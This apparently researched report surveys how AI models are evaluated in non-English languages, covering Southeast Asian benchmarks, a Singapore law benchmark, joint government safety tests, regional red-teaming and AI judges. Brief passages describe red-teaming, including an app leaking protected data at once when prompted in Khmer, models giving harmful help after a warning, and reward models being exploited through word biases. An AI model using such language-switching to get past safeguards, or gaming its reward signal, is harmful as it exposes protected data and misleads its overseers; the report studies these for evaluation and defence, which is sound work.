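AI Singapore has kept the suite up to date. In the slides *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard*, Ngui (2025) listed Burmese and Malay as the next languages and invited contributors for Khmer and Lao. By September 2026 the suite covered seven languages, including Burmese and Malay but not Khmer or Lao. AI Singapore had also added tests of general knowledge and of whether models recognise unsafe prompts. It now runs each model eight times because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

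The results would be useful to any developer selling in the region. SEA-HELM adjusts scores for guessing, so a model that does no better than chance gets about zero.

| Language | NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model | SEA-LION version |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
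| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

NVIDIA's model did badly in Burmese, which an average across languages would have hidden. Even after AI Singapore's training, the model is much weaker in Burmese than in Indonesian.

AI Singapore sets the tests for a leaderboard that includes its own models. It said that a version of its Sea-Lion model based on Alibaba's Qwen had topped the leaderboard for open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*. That ranking may well be accurate, but AI Singapore can train its models with the tests in mind. Evaluation by a separate team using unpublished questions would be more reliable.

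The original suite had no tests of law or medicine, and its reviewers were native speakers and linguists rather than licensed professionals. A hospital in Hanoi could not use a good score in Vietnamese to judge whether a model gets drug doses right.

### A benchmark of Singapore law

Singapore has since begun a separate project to test AI models' professional knowledge. In April 2026, Scale AI, an American company that evaluates models and prepares training data, agreed with IMDA to build a benchmark of Singapore law (Scale AI, 2026). They released it in November as SG-LegalClarify. According to *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026), qualified legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions in ten areas of law. Experts also wrote 12,546 grading criteria, which a panel of three AI models applies.

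In 760 of the questions, the writers deliberately left out facts that affect the answer. For example, the penalty for speeding on a Singapore expressway depends on the vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points. A good model should ask for these details, which a simulated user then supplies.

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, share of mandatory criteria met | 69.8% | 77.8% |
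| Average of 19 models | 53.8% | 63.0% |

The Colombian study did not make this comparison. Web search helped, but models that had it still met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the correct rule. Models without web search asked no questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time.

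Sehwag writes for Scale, which has a commercial interest in persuading governments to commission such tests. Still, the project shows that a small country can recruit lawyers for this work and get results within about seven months.

Singapore's statutes are in English, and Sehwag mentions no Malay, Tamil or Mandarin version of SG-LegalClarify, which tests employment law. SEA-HELM does test Tamil, but neither benchmark would show whether a chatbot gives a Tamil-speaking builder in Singapore the right advice about unpaid wages.

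### India

India spreads similar work across several bodies. Bhashini, a government platform, offers translation and speech tools in Indian languages. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, builds datasets, models and tests. The IndiaAI Mission funds computing, data and Indian models. The cabinet approved it in 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly US$1.25 billion) over five years. In 2025 the government announced a safety institute under the mission, which is meant to work through universities and other partners.

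Bhashini can bring an answer to far more people but doesn't check whether the answer is right. AI4Bharat contributes more directly to oversight, and other countries benefit from its work. SEA-HELM's original Tamil tests of sentiment and reading comprehension came from AI4Bharat's collections. But these tests measure language skills and don't show whether professional advice is correct.

India can't yet rely on AI models to grade answers in its languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises research from 2024 in which people and GPT-4 graded answers in Indian languages. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.49 when they chose the better of two answers, but only 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time. It was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Newer models may do better, but India would need human reviewers to check this.

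India has plenty of doctors and lawyers who could serve as reviewers, even though Samiksha used no clinicians as graders and OpenAI named no lawyers among its examples of IndQA's experts. A public programme could ask medical colleges and bar councils to nominate reviewers by state and language, which would be much harder for a foreign company to arrange.

### Joint tests by government institutes

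Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous behaviour. An international network of them has published three joint exercises, and the second, in early 2025, focused on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations for the exercise, which covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

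Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for graders. Each institute then had people grade the answers in one to three languages, though most languages had few graders and little cross-checking. Across all languages, graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. On privacy, however, English results were worse than those in several other languages.

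An AI judge graded the same answers, and how often it disagreed with people varied widely.

| Language | Human and AI grades differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

These differences matter more than they seem to, because most answers were acceptable and the graders would often have agreed by chance. If the people and the AI judge each accepted 79% of answers, the average for the two models, chance agreement would be 0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67. Kappa would then be about 0.43 for Japanese and 0.55 for Telugu. These are rough estimates, since acceptance rates varied by language.

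The AI judge and human graders disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on another man's hair. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

The Cantonese results show why a test needs to specify a place as well as a language. Canada's institute translated the prompts for Hong Kong but graded the answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, under Canadian law. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016. A grader applying British law would have treated the poem as protected, because its UK copyright lasts until the end of 2035.

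The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The exercise added Hindi but did not include Cantonese or Malay. Two AI judges graded the agents, although the developer of one judge claimed support only for English. Human graders could see the AI judges' verdicts, so they may have agreed with the judges more often than they would have in a blind test.

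*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the previous exercise. The models and tasks changed between the two exercises, so a developer can't assume that a judge it has validated on one kind of Kiswahili answer will work on another.

No Indian institute graded Hindi or Telugu. The institutes that did found people with native fluency, who may not have known how Indian police, banks or courts work. The reports describe the graders' language skills but include little about professional licences. Fluency may be enough to recognise a scam, but not to decide whether a particular loan is legal in India.

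### Singapore's regional red-teaming

In November 2024, IMDA brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asian countries to Singapore for a red-teaming exercise, in which participants try to provoke bad output from a model to find its weaknesses. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers four models, from AI Singapore, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. Participants looked for cultural stereotypes in English and eight regional languages, with Tamil added online.

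The experts first agreed on the main kinds of bias in their own countries. India's group, for example, added caste to a list of categories based largely on an American benchmark, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The experts then acted as ordinary users rather than attackers. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that the experts had flagged in person, and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online event. The annotators rejected about 40% in each case, so even cultural experts' reports needed checking.

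At the in-person event, 86.1% of the accepted examples took only one prompt, and 69.4% were in regional languages. The regional-language share doesn't prove that the models were more biased in those languages, because some participants were more comfortable writing in them than in English.

A second round in 2026 tested whether apps built on AI models would leak protected data. It drew more than 80 participants from 14 countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives early observations, with a full report due later in the year. One participant needed more than an hour to get protected data from an app in English but succeeded at once in Khmer. One case can't show how common this is, and Khmer is among the languages that SEA-HELM doesn't yet test.

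These events give foreign developers evidence that they would struggle to collect themselves. But they take a lot of people's time, and IMDA is looking for ways to automate the testing. It plans to turn the first round's data into benchmarks, which would let developers check new models without bringing everyone back to Singapore.

### Kenya, Uganda, Korea and Latin America

Kenya's safety institute contributed more to the third joint exercise than to the second. It graded and analysed Swahili answers in the second and wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks in the third, though Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that the institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record of dedicated computing. Kenya therefore has people who can judge models, but it may depend on others to run a large test.

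Lack of money doesn't fully explain this arrangement. There is no record that Canada's institute ran models in the three exercises either, and the published reports don't show whether the two countries chose their roles.

Some evaluation needs little computing. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for one study of speech recognition. Sunbird controlled the design, the equipment and the publication of results, but it relied on a Hewlett Foundation grant that would end. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined twelve African projects, all of which ran on temporary resources, such as grants, free computing credits or a role in another institution's exercise.

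South Korea's institute graded Korean answers in the joint exercises and ran some variations of the agent tests. It also worked with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) on a paper about languages with far fewer resources. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that most low-resource languages can't yet be systematically tested for safety. A model must first understand enough of the language for a safety question to mean anything. In the second joint exercise, one model answered a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama with a jumble that included an American village and a film career. A lawyer or doctor could add little by reviewing such an answer.

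Song and colleagues propose testing in stages, starting with whether a model recognises the script and follows simple instructions. A country with few experts could save their time by having fluent speakers rule out models that fail the early stages.

UNDP supports a language project in Mexico in which local communities help decide who owns the data and who shares the revenue. This addresses the complaint that outsiders take a community's work, but the community would still need reviewers to judge a model trained on the data. Colombia's legal benchmark did more to build reviewers' skills, because it gave law students and specialist evaluators practice in finding errors in AI answers, and it did not need a national model to do so.

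### What each programme leaves behind

| Programme | Who supplies the judgment | Licensed professionals | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-HELM | Native speakers and linguists, with AI judges for some tasks | None reported | New languages and tests by 2026 |
| SG-LegalClarify | Legal experts write criteria, AI judges apply them | Yes | First version, November 2026 |
| Joint government tests | Fluent speakers at the institutes, with AI judges | None reported | Three exercises, the last in July 2025 |
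| Singapore's red-teaming | Cultural experts and trained annotators | None reported | 2024 and 2026 |

The main argument for public programmes is that several developers can use the same evaluations. SG-LegalClarify tested 19 models that might otherwise have needed separate tests, each drawing on the same Singaporean lawyers. A public body can also compare competing models under the same conditions, which no developer is well placed to do.

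However, public money doesn't guarantee that the work will continue. Singapore funded its model programme for two years, no longer than many research grants. SEA-HELM has lasted because AI Singapore kept a team working on it. Legal tests need such a team even more, because laws change. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends funding institutions for several years at a time and giving them their own computing resources and the authority to choose what they test.

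### Who decides which answers are correct

A government that pays for a test can influence which answers count as correct. IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveller" responsible for digital inclusion. It considers this combination a strength because it can weigh safety against other interests. But an agency that promotes a country's AI industry may be reluctant to publish results that embarrass local companies.

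The greater danger lies in choosing what to test. In the 2024 exercise, each country's experts named their three main concerns about bias. None of the nine groups chose sexual orientation or disability, and China's list included gender, national identity and geography but not ethnicity or religion. There is no sign that any government dictated these choices, and a limit of three was bound to leave out serious problems. Still, a developer that relied on the lists would learn little about how its model describes gay people in Malaysia or Muslims in China.

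IMDA also advises that the threshold for harm should match a country's "cultural and societal expectations". This makes sense for insults that only local people would recognise, but it works badly for content about a minority that most people in the country dislike, because the majority's expectations may be the source of the bias.

Law has clearer answers, but governments can influence tests of legal knowledge too. A government lawyer can say whether a street protest needs a permit. But whether the police may break up a protest that has no permit can depend on constitutional rights that the government and its critics interpret differently. An official answer key might list only the government's interpretation as correct, and models trained to do well on the test would then repeat it to citizens.

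Developers and foreign institutes also choose evaluation questions and criteria, so leaving governments out would not make evaluation neutral. Researchers who depend on a company's free computing credits may hesitate to criticise it. A better safeguard is to let several bodies contribute. A bar association or university could write some of the questions, and the programme could publish its criteria and record where qualified reviewers disagreed. Scale plans to release part of SG-LegalClarify, which would let outside lawyers check a sample while keeping the rest out of training data.

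### What small states can afford

For a rich country, paying experts is a small part of the cost. By the earlier estimate, a test of ten areas of law would take 1,250 to 2,500 expert hours. At $100 an hour, that is $125,000 to $250,000, less than half of one per cent of Singapore's S$70 million programme. Keeping the test current and grading new models would add to the cost, but Singapore could afford similar work in many fields.

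Poorer countries have less money and fewer specialists, so they would have to choose which subjects to evaluate first. Malawi might start with maternal health and malaria, where wrong answers can kill and many people ask similar questions, and leave company law until later.

National programmes could share everything that doesn't require local knowledge. A July 2026 brief from Stanford HAI argues that governments should manage their dependence on others rather than seek full self-sufficiency in AI. In evaluation, that could mean using another country's computing and testing software while keeping control of the questions and the grading criteria. Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could share a test of Swahili grammar, but each would need its own lawyers to write the questions on dismissal.

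Cambodia could soon begin a national programme to evaluate AI in Khmer. The Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology was a partner in the 2026 red-teaming, and AI Singapore has already invited people to help build Khmer tests. Native speakers could write those tests, much as Filipinos helped to write KALAHI. The programme would also have to recruit Cambodian employment lawyers to find out whether a chatbot gives a garment worker in Phnom Penh the right advice about severance pay.

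## AI models as judges in languages with few experts

A Cambodian programme that had found its employment lawyers would still have thousands of answers to grade each time a new model came out. Most of the recent benchmarks described so far leave the grading to a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's answers. A model judge can grade a thousand answers in Khmer overnight at little cost. But checking whether its grades are any good requires the same scarce experts whose time it would save.

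### How a model judge works

A developer sends the judge the user's question, the answer to grade, a rubric and instructions on how to reply. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt used to grade AI tutors that teach ten African languages to English speakers. Under this prompt, GPT-5.2 gives each answer 1, 3, 5 or 7 points on each of four criteria: following the learner's request, teaching well, getting the language and culture right, and reading naturally. It also gives a short reason for each score.

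Suppose a learner asks how to greet a friend's grandfather in Amharic, and the tutor teaches her *indet neh?* ("how are you?"). The phrase is grammatical, but people use it with male friends and boys, and an older man would expect the polite form. The rubric gives 3 points for language that is correct but socially awkward, and 7 for language that sounds native and uses honorifics properly. A judge that knows Amharic manners might score the answer 7, 5, 3 and 7, an average of 5.5. A judge without that knowledge, which the rubric doesn't supply, might give a 7 instead of the 3, raising the average to 6.5.

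Some judges have a simpler task, such as giving a yes-or-no verdict or picking the better of two answers. A developer can also supply a reference answer that an expert has written or checked, so the judge mainly has to compare two texts.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate an AI judge, a developer has qualified people grade a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's scores, and measures how well its scores agree with theirs. Two people should grade each answer, as in the trial suggested for emigrant reviewers, so that the developer can compare the judge's agreement with them to their agreement with each other.

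This takes much less time than grading everything by hand. At ten minutes per answer, two reviewers could each grade the same 100 answers in about 33 hours of combined work, which even Malawi's four hypothetical obstetricians could manage. The developer can also keep the human grades to test the next judge. But the result applies only to similar answers in the same language. The judge in the German law benchmark, for example, agreed less closely with its reviewers on answers written by models than on those written by people.

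AI judges tend to be weakest in the languages where human grades are hardest to get. Models learn a language mainly from text, so they usually know less about languages with little text. Those languages also tend to have few people available to grade answers, so a judge's mistakes can go unnoticed.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that judges also tend to overrate text from the same model. In a language that only a few models write well, a developer may have little choice but to use a judge closely related to the model it is testing. The two may then share errors. If both learned from Kenyan websites that a dismissed worker has three years to bring a claim, the judge will approve that answer for the woman in Dar es Salaam.

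### How 33 studies checked their judges

The same paper surveys how researchers have validated AI judges outside English. The survey draws on the ACL Anthology, a large online library of computational linguistics papers, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned AI judges, 33 used them to grade text in multilingual or low-resource settings.

| How the paper checked its judge | Papers |
|---|---|
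| Against people or established correct labels, in at least one language | 23 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| No check | 8 |

Three of the eight unchecked judges graded text in low-resource languages. One project used GPT-4o alone to grade Nepali text, citing earlier work on the model's language coverage as justification. Another used three models to score answers in Yoruba. The third used a judge to compare answers in 18 languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and treated its preferences as correct.

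The figure of 23 also offers limited reassurance, because a paper needed to check only one language to count. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with people only in English, where human grades already existed and the judge probably least needed checking.

The survey drew on a single library and a search of only English titles and abstracts, so it may have missed better practice elsewhere, such as in medical journals, but the gaps it found are large. None of the 33 papers includes an indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific islands, and the only sub-Saharan African languages included are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. Ten of the papers used only GPT models as judges.

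### The same answer in 25 languages

Researchers can test an AI judge without hiring graders by showing it the same answer in several languages and checking whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five models, including GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. They used existing parallel translations of datasets, covering 25 languages in all, and gave the judges the correct answers to evaluate, so a perfect judge would have approved every answer in every language.

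Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate grader and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. They report an average of about 0.3, but the results they list for each model and task average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5. Agreement was especially poor for low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor extra multilingual training clearly improved it.

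A judge can have a low kappa even when its verdicts rarely differ between languages. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers, and its kappa was only 0.14. At that approval rate, verdicts in two languages would agree by chance about 95% of the time (0.977² + 0.023²), and the kappa implies that they agreed about 96% of the time.

The mathematics results are more worrying. GPT-4o approved 85% of the correct answers, and its verdicts on the same correct answer in two languages had a kappa of 0.24. Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.745, so actual agreement is 0.745 + 0.24 × 0.255 ≈ 0.81. GPT-4o therefore gave different verdicts in the two languages about one time in five.

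A judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake in every one. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge was most consistent on a set of exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but was right only 56% of the time. On a test about how stories end, its kappa was 0.24 and it was right 74% of the time. Taking a vote across languages didn't reliably improve accuracy, raising it by about a point on four tests and cutting it by 10 and 17 points on the other two. A developer needs correct answers, or people who can supply them, to find out whether a judge is right.

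### Three native speakers of Bashkir

Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had three native speakers score 100 Bashkir texts written by six models. The speakers rated grammar, coherence and correctness of the language from 1 to 5, and agreed with one another fairly well. Three AI judges scored texts from the same models on the same criteria.

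The correlation between the judges and the speakers was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. For correctness of the language it was 0.16, which was not statistically significant. With only 100 texts, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.29 and 0.60 for grammar, and between about zero and 0.35 for correctness.

The speakers agreed with each other about as well on correctness as on grammar, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the last result. The AI judges seem to have missed something that was clear to native speakers.

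The judges' mistakes would have changed a developer's choice of model. For correctness, the speakers gave YandexGPT, a recent model trained largely on Russian, an average of 3.82 and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, 2.33. The judges put GPT-2 slightly ahead, at 2.66 to 2.56. Their averages also fell in a narrower range across all models and criteria, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for the speakers.

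These judges were small open models that a university can run on its own equipment. A leading commercial model might have done much better, but research groups with little money or with confidential data are likely to choose judges like these.

### Medical answers in Thai, Chinese and Japanese

*HealMed* (2026) is a medical benchmark in nine languages, built over two years with 23 physicians and other medical experts. Its AI judge reads each question, an expert-verified reference answer and the model's answer, then scores the model's answer from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, including safety and agreement with the reference. To check the judge, medical experts in three languages used the same scale to score 45 answers each, from three models answering 15 questions.

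The benchmark reports a concordance coefficient for each language. Unlike correlation, concordance falls when one grader is consistently harsher than the other. The usual formula is:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

In the earlier example of scores of 1, 2 and 3 against 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.25.

| | Thai | Chinese | Japanese |
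|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average score | 3.84 | 4.36 | 4.68 |
| Judge's average score | 3.85 | 3.92 | 3.93 |
| Judge within one point of the experts | 95.6% | 88.9% | 64.4% |
| Concordance | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Among the three languages, the judge matched the experts less closely in those with more digital text. It matched them best in Thai, which has the least. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will work in Japanese because it worked in Thai, or because there is a lot of Japanese text online.

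The Japanese result doesn't necessarily show that the judge was wrong. The Japanese experts gave very high marks, so their scores differed little between good and bad answers. This lowers concordance, and the gap between their average and the judge's lowers it further. The experts may have been generous, or they may have recognised good answers that the judge marked down for departing from the reference. The gap was largest on agreement with the reference, where the judge gave 3.71 and the experts gave 4.76. With only 15 questions per language, a few unusual ones could also have had a large effect.

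The judge scored answers lowest in Swahili and Zulu, where no experts checked its scores. It gave less than 3 out of 5 to 47% of the Swahili answers and 60% of the Zulu ones, compared with 10% of the English ones. It also flagged problems with medical terms in half of the Swahili answers and nearly two-thirds of the Zulu ones. The researchers say clinicians had too little time to check every language.

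The models probably were worse in these languages. On tests with fixed correct answers, which need no judge, average accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu. But those tests can't show that terminology was the main problem in the written answers. A developer that spent its budget on fixing Zulu medical terms would be relying on a judge that no Zulu-speaking clinician had checked.

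The judge may also give higher scores to text that sounds translated. When experts improved the wording of machine-translated questions and reference answers, the models' scores fell in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The falls were small, at most 0.15 points, and the revised questions may simply have been harder. If the judge does favour literal translations, models trained on its scores could learn to write that way.

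### Harsh judges and generous ones

If judges always erred in the same direction, developers could adjust for it. Older studies suggested that judges were too generous. The survey of 33 papers cites research in nine languages which found that GPT-4 leaned towards high scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

In the tutoring study, by contrast, native speakers usually gave higher marks than GPT-5.2 when they scored 100 samples in each of the ten African languages on the same four criteria. The gap was widest for teaching quality and for accuracy of language and culture, and narrower for how naturally the answers read. Belay and colleagues think the judge may underestimate teaching quality and miss cultural nuance. The speakers could also have been lenient, as people without teaching experience may not notice a poor explanation.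 The tutors explain African languages in English, so the judge scored mostly English text and might do worse on an answer written entirely in Oromo.

An AI judge that is consistently harsh can still rank models correctly. Its harshness causes more trouble when a developer sets a minimum score for release. A good model may fail in Yoruba if the judge is harsh in that language, and a bad one may pass in a language where the judge is more lenient.

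The strongest evidence in favour of AI judges comes from *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation. It compared the average score of three AI judges with the average score of three people. On 100 items in low-resource languages, the correlation was about 0.8, no weaker than in high-resource languages, and the judges were as strict as the people. In better-resourced languages, the judges scored about 0.3 points lower than the people.

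This directly challenges the idea that judges always fail in smaller languages, and it's better evidence on that point than Fu and Liu's study, which used older models and didn't compare them with people. It doesn't disprove the Bashkir result, since the languages, judges and tasks differ. It also doesn't show that a judge can assess medical or legal advice, because a grammatical sentence can give the wrong dose. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers should validate both the judge and the way they prompt it in each language before relying on the scores.

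### Sorting answers into safe and unsafe

Judges have done better when they sort answers into a few broad groups. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of them. The kappa between the judge and the annotators averaged about 0.64, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Where annotators labelled the same answers, the kappa between them was only slightly higher, at 0.67.

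This task may be easier for several reasons. The judge has only four labels to choose from, and Fu and Liu found that judges were more consistent with yes-or-no verdicts than with scores from 1 to 5. A judge can often recognise a refusal, or instructions for setting fire to a house, from the general meaning of a text. It doesn't need to assess whether a native speaker would have phrased it that way, which was difficult for the Bashkir judges.

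People also agree more about obvious harm than about quality. When OpenAI's physicians judged whether medical answers met particular criteria, their agreement (kappa) was about 0.36, so the AI judge had a much less certain standard to match.

The results by subject support this explanation. Agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators was highest on harmful instructions (0.71) and health misinformation (0.70). It was lower on politics and on gender and caste discrimination (both 0.61), where a label may depend on knowing what a phrase implies locally. It was lowest on deliberately tricky prompts (0.56).

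The comparison with quality grading isn't exact, because the studies used different judges, languages and measures of agreement. The guidelines also allowed human annotators to use Google Translate, so some may have labeled an answer based on its English translation and missed the same local meaning as the judge.

A judge with a kappa of 0.64 can also miss many unsafe answers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 answers and found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe ones safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. It labelled 18.7% of the full set unsafe. At that rate, it would have labelled about 75 of the 400 unsafe, about 60 of them correctly. Adding the 33 it missed gives about 93 unsafe answers, so it would have missed about 35% of them. This estimate is rough because the sample may have had a different mix of answers from the full set. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably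 miss fewer.

Broad safety labels are least useful for answers that a lawyer or doctor needs to check. A polite Swahili message that wrongly states that a dismissed worker in Dar es Salaam has three years to bring her claim contains no threat, slur or criminal advice. *IndicSafe* instructs its judge to label factually wrong answers unsafe, but applying that rule here requires knowledge of Tanzanian employment law.

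## Whether safety and preference training in English carries over to other languages

A developer would need fewer Swahili-speaking reviewers if a model trained in English to refuse dangerous requests also refused them in Swahili. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when training in one language changes a model's behaviour in others. It works well for some kinds of behaviour. But a model can learn from English examples not to help with violence without learning anything about Tanzanian filing deadlines.

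### How English training can change answers in Swahili

Training in English can carry over to other languages because a model represents meaning partly in a form that its languages share. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, and sentences with the same meaning in two languages often produce similar lists. If English training makes the model less likely to write abuse when a certain pattern of numbers occurs, it also makes abuse less likely when Spanish text produces much the same pattern.

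Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found direct evidence in mGPT, a small multilingual model, that the same neurons (small units of computation) contribute to toxic text in different languages. Using English prompts, they identified 36 such neurons out of 196,608. Toxic prompts in many other languages also activated these neurons, some of which promoted words with related meanings in several languages. When the researchers reduced these neurons' activity, the average toxicity score across 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

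Preference training often works through a reward model. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, give the standard formula for training one, which can be written as a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the question, y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training lowers the loss by pushing the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down.

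The formula does not depend on the language. A reward model built from a multilingual model can score a Swahili answer even if every comparison it was trained on was in English. But it learns only from the differences between the answers in those comparisons.

To measure transfer, researchers train a model in some languages and test it in others. They look at how much the untrained languages improve and how large a gap remains:

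gap = failure rate in untrained languages − failure rate in trained languages

To measure quality rather than safety, researchers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's.

### The 2024 studies

Li and colleagues trained several models on 24,576 English examples, each pairing a toxic continuation of a text with a harmless one. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of each. After training, the share of prompts for which mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The training also made the text somewhat less fluent.

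Li and colleagues scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated classifier, so they could study only the languages it supports. Even among these, toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The size of the improvement had a correlation of 0.73 with how closely the model's representation of a language matched its representation of English. Transfer is therefore likely to be weakest in the languages the model has learned least well.

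Wu and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained in one language could improve a model's answers in another. They studied summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and conversation in English, Spanish and Russian. Native or advanced speakers judged answers for some language pairs and, in the best case, preferred the improved model's answers more than 70% of the time. English was often the best language for training the reward model.

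Sometimes a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the language being tested. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to give higher scores to certain words in its own language, which a model writing in that language can exploit. A model writing in Spanish would have less opportunity to exploit an English reward model's bias towards particular English words.

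Their method assumes that a good answer in English is still good when translated into Spanish. This is reasonable for a news summary, though they acknowledge that it may fail where culture matters. The assumption fails for legal advice whenever the translation's readers live under different laws.

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) compared preference training in English alone with preference training in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. Each version started from Cohere's Aya 23 8B and used about 50,000 prompts. In languages left out of training, the English-only version won 46.3% of comparisons with the original model, and the five-language version won 54.9%. The judge could declare ties, so a model could win less than half of its comparisons and still be better than the original. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore get more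 transfer by spreading it over a few varied languages.

This result may not apply to professional advice. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, and the test questions avoided references to particular cultures and places. An AI reward model also ranked the answers used for training, and it usually ranked the machine-translated answer lower. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more natural wording rather than better content.

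Preference training on mostly English data can also make models worse at answering questions in other languages, according to earlier research cited by Li and colleagues. Such training could make a model more polite in Swahili but make its factual answers in that language less accurate.

### Shared refusals

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that models' refusals of harmful requests share much of the same internal structure across languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied two small open models and found that refusals in English and in other languages depend partly on the same small set of neurons. The models tended to be safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English.

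This helps explain why English safety training works in other languages, but unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the neurons behind English refusals, using examples translated into several languages, the models became safer in languages other than English. But the training still required text in those languages.

### Training on four languages and testing on ten

The best recent evidence for transfer to untrained languages comes from *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy is given a harmful question in Bengali, for example, along with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student copy gets only the Bengali question. Training then makes the student's choice of words more like the teacher's, so nobody has to write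 or grade example answers in Bengali.

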